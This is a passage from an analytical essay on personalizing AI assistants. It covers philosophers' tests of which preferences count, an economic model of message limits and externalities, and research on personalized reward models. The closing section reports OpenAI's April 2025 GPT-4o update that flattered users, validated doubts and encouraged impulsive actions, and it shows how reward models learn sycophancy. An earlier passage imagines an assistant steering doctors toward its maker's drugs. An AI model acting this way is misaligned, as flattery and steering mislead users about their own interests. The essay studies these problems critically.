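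How much Mill's principle protects then depends on what counts as reducing somebody's welfare. If Ben's distress at the thought of the story counts, the principle protects almost nothing. It works only if "harm" means damage that doesn't depend on his opinion of Ann, such as damage to his health, property or reputation.

Ronald Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, which are about a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. In his example, a white applicant may favour a law school that excludes black students because the exclusion improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only personal preferences, because otherwise people's chances of getting what they want would depend partly on whether others respect them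 or approve of their way of life.

Dworkin described counting external preferences as a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving them out undercounts the people who hold them. Chang agrees that "double counting" assumes the conclusion, and gives a different reason for leaving them out. People add up everyone's welfare because they think everyone deserves equal concern, so they shouldn't give weight to preferences that deny somebody this concern. This reason is strongest against racial hatred and applies less obviously to Ben's preference, since he may respect Ann as an equal and still believe that blasphemy is wrong. Chang thinks Ben's moral views can shape his own life but can't justify imposing them on Ann.

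Dworkin's test can also exclude too many preferences. He suggested ignoring even personal preferences if they depend on moral or political views. Chang objects that a government would then have a reason to discourage environmentalists from recycling, because the satisfaction they get from it wouldn't count. Applied to assistants, the same rule would ignore a vegetarian's wish for recipes without meat, or Ben's wish that his own assistant never write blasphemy for him. Chang would count both, because each concerns only the user's own assistant.

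John Harsanyi originally excluded preferences motivated by sadism, envy, resentment or malice from the measure of social welfare, arguing that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. He also excluded moral preferences, but kept altruistic ones, such as wanting a friend to do well. He later accepted Dworkin's argument for excluding all external preferences.

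Unlike Mill, Harsanyi allowed some interference for a person's own good. He distinguished people's manifest preferences, which their behaviour shows, from the true preferences they would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully and calmly. If Ann's violent stories do keep her awake, and she would give them up if she knew that, her sister's warning serves Ann's true preferences.

### A blasphemous story and a bomb

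The three tests give different results when people object to Ann's private story or to an assistant that explains how to make a bomb. Harsanyi's column uses his earlier view.

| Objection | Mill | Dworkin | Harsanyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben believes nobody should read blasphemy | No reason to interfere | Leave out | Leave out |
| Someone dislikes Ann and wants to spoil her pleasure | No reason to interfere | Leave out | Leave out |
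| A friend worries that blasphemy is bad for Ann | No reason to interfere | Leave out | Count |
| A neighbour fears that a bomb will kill him | Reason to interfere | Count | Count |
| Someone far away feels sorry for possible victims | Only the harm to the victims matters | Leave out | Count |

Under Mill's and Dworkin's tests, none of these objections counts against the story. Harsanyi's earlier test protects it less, because the friend's preference is altruistic and therefore counts. If enough believers sincerely worried about Ann, their combined concern could outweigh her wish to read the story. It is also unclear whether this test counts the distress of people who neither wish Ann ill nor make a moral judgement. Harsanyi's later view excludes both the concern and the distress, as Dworkin's does.

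Everyone who might be near the bomb has a personal interest in not being killed, so there is a case for refusing to give the instructions under all three tests. Dworkin's test excludes the sympathy of people far away, but that changes little because the victims' own interests still count. Dworkin's and Harsanyi's tests both exclude a would-be attacker's wish to make people suffer but include a student's curiosity.

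Mill's principle is a test of when a developer may interfere, whereas Dworkin and Harsanyi address which preferences to add up. Suppose each curious person gains one point from the instructions and an attack takes ten million points from its victims. Adding these up favours refusing only if more than one request in ten million leads to an attack. If the true figure were one in a hundred million, both Dworkin's and Harsanyi's sums would favour answering. Mill's principle could still permit a refusal because of the risk to others, but it doesn't set a minimum for that risk.

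Limiting individual losses can change the result of such a sum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives ways to train a system to maximize total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. These methods apply when people's welfare is a linear function of a fixed set of features. Such a limit could stop thousands of mild dislikes from depriving Ann of something that matters greatly to her. But if the measure of welfare included Ben's distress, and it were intense enough, the limit would protect him from her story instead. The developer therefore has to decide which preferences count before setting the limit.

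None of the tests is easy to apply to developers' data. A judge who gives the blasphemous story a low score may not want to read it, or may want nobody to read it, and the score doesn't show which. Dworkin saw the same problem in democratic votes, which mix personal and external preferences. He thought external preferences were especially likely to affect votes on free expression and personal choices, so he defended rights to both that a majority could not override. A developer can likewise protect private fiction before asking anybody what the assistant should write.

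A developer that asks people for their preferences also needs their reasons. If people want one setting for themselves and another for others, that may indicate a problem like the one with self-driving cars, or it may indicate only disapproval. The developer could also ask what people would lose if somebody else used the setting. Ben could answer that a bomb might kill him, but his only answer about Ann's story would be that he would hate to know she was reading it.

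## Choosing between free settings, charges, groups and a common rule

A developer who has found an effect on other people and decided that it counts still has to choose how to respond. One option is to fix a single setting for everybody, but this can leave people worse off overall than having no rule.

### Three traders and a crowded market

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe trade in a small online market, and their AI assistants send messages offering goods to the other traders. The messages bring in business, but each one also costs every other trader some time. If trader i's assistant sends x_i messages a day, trader i's welfare is

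a_i x_i − x_i²/2 − c × (messages sent by the other two)

The number a_i measures how useful messages are to that trader, and each extra message is worth less to the sender than the one before. Let a_i be 10 for Ana, 6 for Ben and 4 for Chloe, and let c, the number of points lost by receiving one message, be 1.

If the traders choose for themselves, each stops at x_i = a_i, when another message would bring them no gain. But every message takes a combined two points from the other two traders, so the total is highest when each trader sends two fewer.

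| Arrangement | Messages from Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 10, 6, 4 | 40 | 4 | −8 | 36 |
| Best total | 8, 4, 2 | 42 | 6 | −6 | 42 |
| Best single setting | 14/3 each | 26.4 | 7.8 | −1.6 | 32.7 |
| Best upper limit | 8, 6, 4 | 38 | 6 | −6 | 38 |

Moving from free choice to the best total makes every trader two points better off. Each loses two points by sending fewer messages and saves four points by receiving four fewer. Welfare figures are rounded.

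The best single setting does worse overall than free choice, because Ana loses 13.6 points and the other two gain only 10.2 between them. It cuts Ana's messages by more than half and makes Chloe's assistant send more than she wants. Yet Ben and Chloe both prefer it to free choice, so it would win a majority vote.

An upper limit of eight messages works better because it applies to everyone but changes only Ana's behaviour. Her last message of the day is worth half a point to her and takes two points from the others. In this model, some upper limit is always better than free choice, because it can be set high enough to remove only messages that the heaviest sender barely values. Such a limit is an example of Gârbacea's bounded personalization.

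### When a single setting beats free choice

With n traders, let k = c(n − 1), which is the total cost that one message places on everybody else. Adding up everyone's welfare, and counting each message's cost against its sender, gives

Total = sum over all traders of [(a_i − k)x_i − x_i²/2]

Each trader's part of this sum is highest at x_i = a_i − k. Sending any other number lowers it by half the square of the difference.

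Under free choice, everybody sends k too many, so the total falls short of the best by nk²/2. The best single setting is the average of the a_i minus k, and its shortfall is n/2 times the variance of the a_i, meaning their average squared distance from the mean. The single setting therefore beats free choice when

(c(n − 1))² > variance of the a_i

For Ana, Ben and Chloe the variance is about 6.2, so the single setting is better when c is above about 1.25. The formula holds as long as the single setting is above zero.

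A single setting works well when each choice harms other people a lot and users want similar things. If the three values of a_i were 7, 7 and 6, the single setting would fall only a third of a point short of the best total. The case for a rule depends on the total harm to everyone, so an effect that is tiny for each person can still justify one if it reaches a million people.

Because the loss is squared, weak effects matter very little. If c were 0.1, even the best arrangement would beat free choice by only 0.06 points, and the burden of running almost any rule would outweigh that gain.

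At the other extreme, suppose each message harmed the others by 12 points in total. The best number of messages would then be zero for all three traders, so applying the same ban to all of them would lose nothing. Sexual images of real people made without their consent are like this on any ordinary view of the harm. Some users want such images much more than others do, but that is no reason to give them different settings.

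### What the example leaves out

Calling 36 better than 32.7 assumes that a point for Ana is worth the same as a point for Chloe. Moving from free choice to the best total is an improvement even without this assumption, because it benefits everyone.

The example also treats messages as useless to whoever receives them. If each message instead helped the other traders by a point, free choice would produce too few, and the best numbers would be 12, 8 and 6. In reality some messages help and others waste time, so a limit on their number may remove the useful ones. Each message also adds the same burden in the example, whereas the hundredth message in an inbox probably adds more than the first.

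Chloe does badly under all four arrangements. She would leave the market if that spared her from reading messages, but the model doesn't allow anyone to leave. Everyone affected in the model is also a sender, so each person can gain from mutual restraint and offer restraint in return. A pedestrian or the woman in an edited photograph, by contrast, has no setting of her own to give up.

### Oates's theorem and the objection to it

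Economists have studied this trade-off in government. In 1972 Wallace Oates asked which public services local governments should control and which the central government should. His decentralization theorem covers services that affect only the area providing them and cost no less to provide centrally. If each area chooses the level best for its residents, the result is at least as good as under any single level set everywhere. The earlier proof about independent choices gives the same result for users and their assistants.

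Services often benefit outsiders too, as when people visit a park in the next town. A town that counts only its own residents' benefits will then provide too little. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) describes Oates's remedy, a matching grant in which the central government pays part of the cost of each unit a town provides. The government pays a larger share when more of the benefit goes to outsiders. Each town still chooses how much to provide, but the price it pays reflects the benefit to its neighbours. An AI developer could similarly give users a discount on work that helps others, such as reporting errors in shared documents.

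Oates's comparison assumes that a central government would provide the same level of service everywhere. Besley and Coate (1999), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, find this hard to justify for services such as roads, parks and airports. If a well-meaning central government could vary the level, it could respect local tastes and account for effects on neighbours. In the market example, a developer deciding for all three traders could choose 8, 4 and 2. So even if users' choices need coordinating, they may not need to be the same.

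Besley and Coate argue that the case for local control then has to rest on the politics of central decisions. In their model, two districts elect representatives to a legislature that decides spending in both and pays for it from a shared tax. If the legislature is uncooperative, whoever holds power can spend the money mainly on their own district. A more cooperative legislature shares the benefits, but voters then have a reason to elect someone who wants more spending than they do, because the other district pays part of the bill. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the model favours local control when effects on neighbours are weak and central control when they are strong.

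A developer that centrally sets a different limit for each trader faces similar problems. If it asks each trader for their a_i and subtracts two, Ana can claim that hers is 12 and go on sending ten messages. The developer may also be tempted to set higher limits for customers who pay more. A fixed upper limit is less precise than individual limits, but it leaves less room for lying and favouritism, and outsiders can check it more easily.

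A central decision can also set a minimum. *Tobin Meets Oates* examines a system in which the central government guarantees everyone a minimum level of a service and local governments may add to it. When people care about others having enough of the service, this system is more efficient than the others studied for a relevant range of preferences. A similar approach could address the earlier complaint that an assistant gives fuller legal help to people with English-sounding names. The developer could guarantee everyone the same standard of help and let users ask for more detail.

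### Leaving the effect alone

James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine pointed out in 1962 that an external effect can be real and still not be worth changing. Their test was whether the people affected would gain enough from a change to compensate the person who would have to make it.

The answer can be no for Chloe's long emails to Ana. Suppose Chloe loses one point for each word she cuts and Ana gains half a point. Ana couldn't offer Chloe enough to cut a single word. With the traders' messages, though, Ana loses half a point by sending nine instead of ten, and the others gain two. Ben and Chloe could together give her one point to do it, and all three would gain.

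The best arrangement can still include large external effects. At 8, 4 and 2 messages, the traders lose 28 points a day to each other's messages. A developer could eliminate this loss only by stopping all messages, which would reduce the total from 42 to zero.

Remedies also cost something to run. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, counts doing nothing among the options and expects regulation to commonly cost more than it gains. In the market example, limiting messages can gain at most six points a day over free choice. If finding and enforcing the right limits uses up seven points a day, the developer should not set any.

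This reasoning can make inaction look better than it is. Those affected may be too poor to offer much, or may not know about the effect, as when writers' styles converge. Leaving things alone is also a choice to put the senders' interests first, since it lets them impose the burden on others.

### Bargaining over who gives way

Economists before Coase mostly asked how to restrain whoever causes a harm. Coase argued that the problem is reciprocal, because protecting one person imposes a loss on another.

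In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farm and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy three tons a year and three steers destroy six, so the third steer costs the farmer $3. If the rancher is liable for the damage, keeping the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer will pay him up to $3 not to keep it, and he loses that payment by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it adds more than $3 to the value of his meat, so the liability rule affects who pays but not how many cattle he keeps.

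This result depends on bargaining taking no time, effort or money, an assumption Coase calls very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Ana, Ben and Chloe could manage this, though Ana would gain another two points if she went back to ten messages while the others kept their promises. A market of a million traders has about 500 billion pairs who might need to agree. With self-driving cars, nobody knows beforehand which pedestrian and which passenger would need to negotiate.

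Buchanan thought people were generally ready to pay for the costs they impose or to join in arrangements that remove them, according to *Why markets do not fail. Buchanan on voluntary cooperation and externalities* (Marciano, 2010). The public finance economist Richard Musgrave doubted this, arguing that if people were so willing to contribute, governments wouldn't need the law to collect taxes. Both could be right about different groups, since three traders who deal with each other every day have reasons to cooperate that a million strangers lack.

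Bargaining would be wrong for the photographs on X even if it were easy. To protect herself, a woman would have to pay everyone who might ask Grok to undress her, and anyone who wanted money could threaten to make a request. Coase considers a similar tactic, in which the rancher keeps extra cattle in order to be paid to remove them. He dismisses it because it doesn't affect the final number of cattle. But he is asking how to get the most valuable production and explicitly leaves fairness aside, so his argument doesn't show that anyone should have to pay to be left alone.

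His point about reciprocity is more useful when the person affected can easily avoid the harm. Suppose each trader can spend three points a day on a tool that sorts incoming messages, so that the messages take no time to deal with and useful ones still get through. Everyone could then send as many as they liked, and the total would be 67, well above the 42 that restraint alone can achieve. Korinek and Balwit list "architecture" among the ways to align AI systems with society, alongside norms, laws and markets, and a sorting tool is one example. A developer who considers only how to restrain senders will miss this solution.

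Coase also points out that someone who owns both the ranch and the farm can decide how many cattle to keep without bargaining. Similarly, a company that supplies all three traders' assistants could set how many messages each one sends. But the landowner bears the losses on all of his land, whereas the company loses money from the traders' wasted time only if they leave or complain. If Ana can switch to another company whose assistant sends ten messages, the first company can't hold her to eight. Only a rule that the market's operator or a government applies to every assistant in the market could do that.

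### Charges and liability

A charge of two points per message would lead each trader to stop at the best number. Ana would send only the eight messages worth at least two points to her. The developer has to know how much a message harms other people, but not how much Ana values sending it, so she has nothing to gain by lying about that. Marciano describes a similar proposal that Buchanan made in 1952, that the price of using a crowded road should account for how much each driver worsens the service for everyone else.

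The charge doesn't have to be exact to help. If it is t points per message, with t no more than four, the total is 42 − 1.5(t − 2)². A charge of one or three points gives 40.5, which is still better than free choice. At four points, twice the correct charge, the total is 36, the same as with no charge.

These totals include the money the traders pay, on the assumption that somebody benefits from it. At two points per message, Ana pays 16 points, Ben 8 and Chloe 4. If the developer keeps all of it, every trader is worse off than under free choice. Dividing it equally among the traders leaves Ana with about 35 points, less than the 40 she had under free choice. Fixed refunds of 16, 8 and 4 would make each trader two points better off, but the refunds can't rise when a trader sends more, or the charge would no longer discourage extra messages.

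Instead of charging money, a developer might make each message tedious to send, for example by requiring the sender to solve a puzzle first. If each puzzle were as unpleasant as losing two points, the traders would again send 8, 4 and 2 messages. But nobody would receive the 28 points they lost, so the total would be 14, far below the total under free choice.

Liability works like a charge that goes to the people affected. If every sender owes each recipient one point per message, the traders again send 8, 4 and 2, but Ana ends up with 32 points, Ben with 8 and Chloe with 2. This is fairer to people who mostly receive messages, but it weakens their reasons to protect themselves. A trader who gets full compensation for every message won't spend three points on a sorting tool. Similarly, Coase points out that a farmer who is compensated for trampled crops may keep planting where the cattle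 walk, even when it would be cheaper for the rancher to pay him to leave that strip empty.

Liability also requires somebody to trace the harm to whoever caused it and put a price on it. This is feasible for messages that carry the sender's name, but much harder for an anonymous picture or for a language that thousands of writers have each made slightly more uniform. Charges have a further problem when the harm is serious, because people who can afford to pay may continue to cause it. A fee for setting a car to protect its passenger whatever the danger to pedestrians would reserve that setting for the rich, whose cars would still kill pedestrians.

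### Splitting users into groups

Another option is to build separate AI systems for separate groups, which Conitzer and colleagues compare to diners splitting up between restaurants. Developers could form the groups beforehand, with each country building a system from its own citizens' feedback, or collect everyone's feedback first and group people by their answers. A group that felt badly served could also pool its resources and build its own system.

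Grouping users can capture most of the benefit of individual settings. Ana could be in one group, and Ben and Chloe in another with a single shared setting. If Ana sends eight messages and the others send three each, the total is 41, one point below the best possible. The loss is small because Ben and Chloe want similar numbers. In the same way, a developer could serve a million users with a few dozen settings.

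But those settings were chosen with harm to the other group in mind. If each group instead chooses what is best for its own members, Ana's assistant goes back to sending ten messages, Ben's and Chloe's send four each, and the total falls to 38. Compared with free choice, Ana and Chloe each gain two points and Ben loses two. Ben and Chloe have coordinated with each other, but nothing makes Ana consider their time.

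Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with restaurants fails here, because separate AI systems may have to deal with each other. They think research on cooperative AI may help, but that it may be best to avoid creating systems with competing goals at all. Grouping can also divide people unnecessarily.

It is also uncertain whether people would sort themselves into suitable groups. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout suggested that people reveal which public services they want by moving to a town that provides them. The evidence that Agrawal and colleagues review is mixed. Eberts and Gronberg found that when a metropolitan area had more school districts, incomes within each district varied less, as would happen if people sorted themselves. Banzhaf and Walsh found people moving to areas where industrial pollution had fallen. But Rhode and Strumpf found that communities had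 become more alike over time, whereas sorting should have made them more different. One explanation is that people with different tastes need each other at work.

Changing assistants is easier than moving house, so users might sort themselves by preference more readily than residents do. But they may also choose an assistant because it is cheap or their employer pays for it. Colleagues who disagree about how an assistant should behave may still need to use the same one for shared documents.

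### The cost of deciding together

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compare two costs of deciding on a rule for everybody. External costs are the losses a person can expect from what other people decide. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement. If more people have to agree before a decision takes effect, external costs fall because fewer people can have a decision forced on them, but decision costs rise because more people need persuading and each can hold out for a better deal.

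These invented figures, for 100 users deciding on a rule, show how the comparison works:

| Users who must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 81 |
| 51 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 75 | 8 | 25 | 33 |
| 100 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

A simple majority has the lowest sum here. If the decision could do five times as much harm to those who lose, the external costs would be five times as high, and requiring 75 users to agree would have the lowest sum.

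The users should also compare these sums with what they would lose without a collective rule. If the effects of free choice lose them 25 points, even the best way of deciding is worse than having no rule if it loses them 30. Marciano reports that Buchanan and Tullock concluded that external effects can justify acting together without justifying action by the state, because people may be able to make a voluntary arrangement. For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe could form a traders' association with its own limit on messages.

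One objection is that counting costs this way favours whatever arrangement already exists. The table gives unanimity an external cost of zero because nobody can have a new decision forced on them, but people can also lose when a decision fails to pass. Suppose the traders start from free choice and all three must agree to any change. Ana can veto the upper limit of eight, because under it she would lose two points while Ben and Chloe would gain two each. If the limit were already in place, Ben or Chloe could veto its removal. The traders would therefore keep whichever arrangement they started with, although their interests are the same in both cases.

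A defender of unanimity can answer that Ben and Chloe could pay Ana three points to accept the limit, leaving all three better off. But this brings back the costs of bargaining and makes Ben and Chloe pay for relief from a cost that Ana imposes on them. A better answer is that people should choose how to make decisions before they know which side they will be on. A trader who might turn out to be either Ana or Chloe would worry both about harmful rules passing and about useful rules failing. But she would then have to add the cost of failed rules to the table, which would make unanimity look worse.

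The starting point matters most when the harm is serious. If an assistant makes nude images of real people until all its users agree that it should stop, one user who wants the images can keep them available. If it instead refuses until everyone who might appear in the images agrees, any one of those people can keep the refusal in place.

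## Fitting the assistant to each user where choices are free

Even where users' choices are independent, the developer has to find out which setting suits each user. Ana can ask for 50-word answers, but she may find it harder to say what makes an explanation clear to her, and she won't compare hundreds of answers to help the assistant work it out.

Researchers often study this problem with PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which about 1,500 people in 75 countries gave feedback on language models' answers to prompts about values. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, note that the participants often disagreed. But participants responded to different prompts, so their choices may differ partly because they saw different answers. PRISM therefore gives only indirect evidence of how often two people would disagree over the same answer.

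### What the developer can change for each user

**Written instructions and memory.** Ana can write down what she wants as an instruction. It takes effect at once, and she can read and change it.

With memory, an assistant can learn a user's preferences without the user having to write them out. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divides this process into three steps. First, a language model goes through the user's past conversations and lists lasting facts about them, such as that they are a Java developer or prefer bullet points. When the user asks something new, a model picks the relevant facts, and then it writes an answer that takes them into account. Gârbacea points out that a model can process only so much text at once, so the system has to summarize a long history and loses some of it.

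**A hidden variable for each user.** Other methods learn from users' choices between answers. Variational preference learning (VPL), a 2024 method, converts a user's past choices into a short list of numbers. The meanings of these numbers aren't set in advance but are learned in training, according to what best predicts people's choices. The reward model scores an answer using both the answer and the user's numbers. All users share one reward model, so adding a user requires only a new list of numbers.

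**A weighted mix of shared components.** Here, the reward model gives every answer several scores, and each user has a weight for each score. If φ_k(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x on component k, and w_ik is the weight that user i gives that component, the user's reward is

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ_1(x, y) + w_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + w_iK φ_K(x, y)

Suppose there are two components, plain language and detail. Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and Chloe's are 0.2 and 0.8.

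| Answer | Plain language | Detail | Score for Ana | Score for Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, Ana has a 73% chance of preferring A and Chloe an 88% chance of preferring B. Real components have no names, because training learns them together with the weights from many users' comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label their components from the answers with extreme scores, and the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

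Changing all of a model's weights for each user would take too much data and storage, so *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) gives each user an adapter, a compact set of weight changes. Each adapter is a product, BW_i, where all users share the matrix B and only W_i is personal. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full set of changes has about 16.8 million numbers, while W_i has about 33,000 if B has eight columns. However, users can't read an adapter the way they can read an instruction.

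With a personalized reward model, the developer can train the assistant as before. Alternatively, the developer can leave the assistant unchanged, have it generate several answers and show the user the one with the highest score.

### Placing a new user with a few comparisons

With a weighted mix, the developer can do as *LoRe* (2025) does and learn the components once, then keep them fixed for new users. Each new user's comparisons then only have to determine a handful of weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recommends having far more shared parameters than personal ones for the same reason.

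Suppose Ben is a new user whose weights on plain language and detail add up to 1. Answer A scores two points higher than B on plain language and three points lower on detail, so if his weight on plain language is w, A's lead is 2w − 3(1 − w). That is positive when w is above 0.6, so if Ben chooses A, his w is probably above 0.6. He then compares C and D, where C scores one point higher on plain language and four points lower on detail. C leads only when w is above 0.8, so if he chooses D, his w is probably between 0.6 and 0.8.

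Two comparisons aren't enough, because people choose inconsistently when they like two answers almost equally. If Ben's weight is 0.7, he has a 62% chance of choosing A and a 62% chance of choosing D, so he makes both choices only 39% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues found that 10 to 20 comparisons can be enough if the developer selects them well. Their system asks about the pair of answers whose result is most uncertain given the user's earlier choices. Fifteen comparisons selected this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

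Better initial weights also help. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, train these weights by repeatedly adapting them to a few of one user's comparisons, testing the adapted weights on that user's other comparisons, and adjusting the initial weights to improve the result. Users whose choices are hard to predict count for more in training, which keeps the majority from dominating the initial weights.

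A few comparisons can't fit the assistant to a user whose preference the components don't capture. If Chloe cares about whether an answer gives its sources, but no component measures this, no choice of weights can represent her preference. Limits on the weights can also exclude some preferences. LoRe requires weights of zero or more that add up to 1, so with a single component it gives everyone the same ranking of answers. It then can't serve someone who dislikes what the others like, unless the developer allows negative weights.

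Preferences also change with the situation. Gârbacea notes that the same person may want something different when exploring a topic than when making a critical decision. If Ben makes all his comparisons on a quiet evening, they may misrepresent what he wants when his boiler is leaking.

### How much personalization has helped

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their weighted mix on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of answers, and the system learned their weights from these choices. Without knowing that the purpose had changed, the volunteers then compared 15 ordinary answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o with versions personalized for them. They preferred the personalized versions 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

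This is good evidence that people preferred the new versions, but it doesn't show that the individual weights were the reason. Most people might have liked the same changes. A stronger test would also show each volunteer versions personalized for somebody else.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran this kind of comparison on existing data. Besides PRISM, they used Community Alignment, a study of 15,000 people in five countries. They took 200 English-speaking users from it, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Their method splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On Community Alignment, a general-purpose reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices correctly, and their model predicted about 67%. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point,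 so the gain came from what users had in common. On both datasets, a user's own weights predicted their choices about as accurately as a random other user's weights did.

They then fitted personal weights for 60 new users. With five comparisons from each user, predictions using personal weights were about 1.2 percentage points less accurate than those using the shared weights alone, because the personal weights fitted the noise in a few choices. With more comparisons, personal weights predicted as well as the shared weights, but never better.

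One explanation is that the method can't detect individual preferences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences with as little data as PRISM has. It could still miss weaker preferences, or ones that the underlying reward model doesn't capture. Even when tested on invented users with known preferences, it matched only about half to the right preferences.

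Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the software released with LoRe. The software stored the answer a person chose as plain text and the rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation, and its accuracy was about 98%. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the general reward model. Eldagla and colleagues report that the LoRe researchers confirmed in correspondence that the problem had affected their published figures.

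Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took questions from real users, with a list of what each user wanted from the answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote two answers to each question, one that met those wishes and one that did not. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model picked the answer that met the wishes.

| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
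|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, trained on the same task | 59.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
| VPL, with a hidden variable for each user | 58.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |

VPL gained about ten points in one domain and six in another, but lost one point in the third. Another personalized method, PAL, did little better than guessing. Gemini did best, although Ma and colleagues gave it no information about the user. Gemini had also written the answers, which may have helped it. Human raters gave the rejected answers lower marks for helpfulness, so a model could pick some of the right answers on general quality alone. Each user supplied only one question, so methods that learn from a user's history had very little data.

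Zhang and colleagues asked three human judges to compare personalized answers from five current models with generic ones. The judges rated 54.6% of the personalized answers as no better than the generic ones. The best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only slightly above neutral. But the judges were rating answers written for other people, and may not have valued things the users would have liked.

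The largest gains have come in tests with simulated users. In one test, Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play 84 users, each with two distinct traits, such as liking long answers. After 20 comparisons, answers personalized with their method beat ordinary ones 85% of the time, and VPL's did so 80% of the time. Real people's preferences are rarely so distinct. For a trait like length, the developer may do better to offer a setting than to infer the user's preference. But inferring preferences can work better than following written instructions. In a simulation based on PRISM, answers that followed instructions written by the participants won 62% of the time, while Shenfeld and colleagues' method won 77% after five comparisons. A language model judged the answers, so real users might disagree.

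### When the company has its own aims

These methods help users only if the company that makes the assistant wants to serve them. An assistant made by a drug company might steer doctors towards the company's own products, and learning more about each doctor could make it better at this. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* examines whether competition can protect users in such cases.

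In the paper's model, each company first commits to a policy, a rule for how its assistant will converse. If policies are user-specific, the company can set a different rule for each user. Users then choose a company, talk to its assistant and act on what they learn. The model assumes they choose the company whose assistant serves them best.

The guarantee requires that, for at least some of the companies, each company's gain is a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, so that its interest in one doctor's decision doesn't depend on what another doctor does. Each user's welfare must also be a weighted mix of those companies' interests in that user, with no negative weights. No company has to share the user's goals, but the companies' biases have to balance out. Competition doesn't help a doctor if every company wants her to overprescribe.

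When these conditions hold exactly, every stable outcome leaves each user at least as well off as they would be with a perfectly aligned assistant that used only the information those companies have in common. An outcome is stable if no company can gain by changing only its own policies.

Suppose a doctor's welfare is half of company A's interest in her plus half of company B's, and a more honest assistant would make her ten points better off. The two companies' interests must then rise by ten points on average, so at least one company gains ten or more points by offering her that assistant. User-specific policies let it do this without changing what anyone else gets, so the original outcome wasn't stable. If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors.

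A company that must use one policy for everybody can't separate its users in this way. In the paper's example, one company knows which of two treatments a patient needs. A doctor scores 1 for choosing the right treatment and 2/3 for referring the patient to a specialist, which is her best option if she doesn't know which treatment is right. The company gains more when she chooses correctly, so it tells her.

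A second doctor with the same aims then joins, but the company wants her to make referrals. Half its payoff now depends on whether she does. These are the results:

| Who gets the information | Company | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| First doctor only | 3/4 | 1 | 2/3 |

With a single policy, the company chooses between the first two rows and tells neither doctor anything. The first doctor's score falls from 1 to 2/3 because the second doctor joined. With user-specific policies, the company picks the third row and the first doctor loses nothing. In general, user-specific policies preserve the existing users' guarantee when someone new arrives, but the newcomer gets no guarantee. A single policy can still serve everyone if each company can share all its information and meets a stricter condition, which is that its own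 interest is a mix of its users' welfare. The company in this example stopped meeting that condition when the second doctor joined.

The researchers checked the conditions against American survey answers, treating demographic groups as users and language models as companies. Combinations of several models matched each group's answers better than the best single model, and adding models improved the match. But the models weren't competing for users, and the test measured average errors, while the guarantee depends on the largest error.

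The guarantee concerns only users' own welfare. In the model, a doctor's welfare depends on her own action and the facts of the case. If she likes to prescribe antibiotics freely because it pleases her patients, competition can give her an assistant that makes this easy, while other people suffer the resistant infections that result.

### Flattery

Users may not recognize which assistant serves them best if an assistant flatters them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In May, the company said that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

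OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in OpenAI's usual evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its launch process and released the update.

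The update changed the model for everyone, so it wasn't strictly a failure of personalization, but personalized reward models learn from the same kind of approval, one user at a time. Suppose a reward model has two components, agreement with the user and candour, and Ben's choices between comments on his poems give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. When he asks about a risky business plan, an encouraging answer scores 4 on agreement and 1 on candour, and a frank answer scores 1 on agreement and 4 on candour. The encouraging answer gets the higher weighted total, 3.1 to 1.9, although Ben may want frankness when his savings are at stake.

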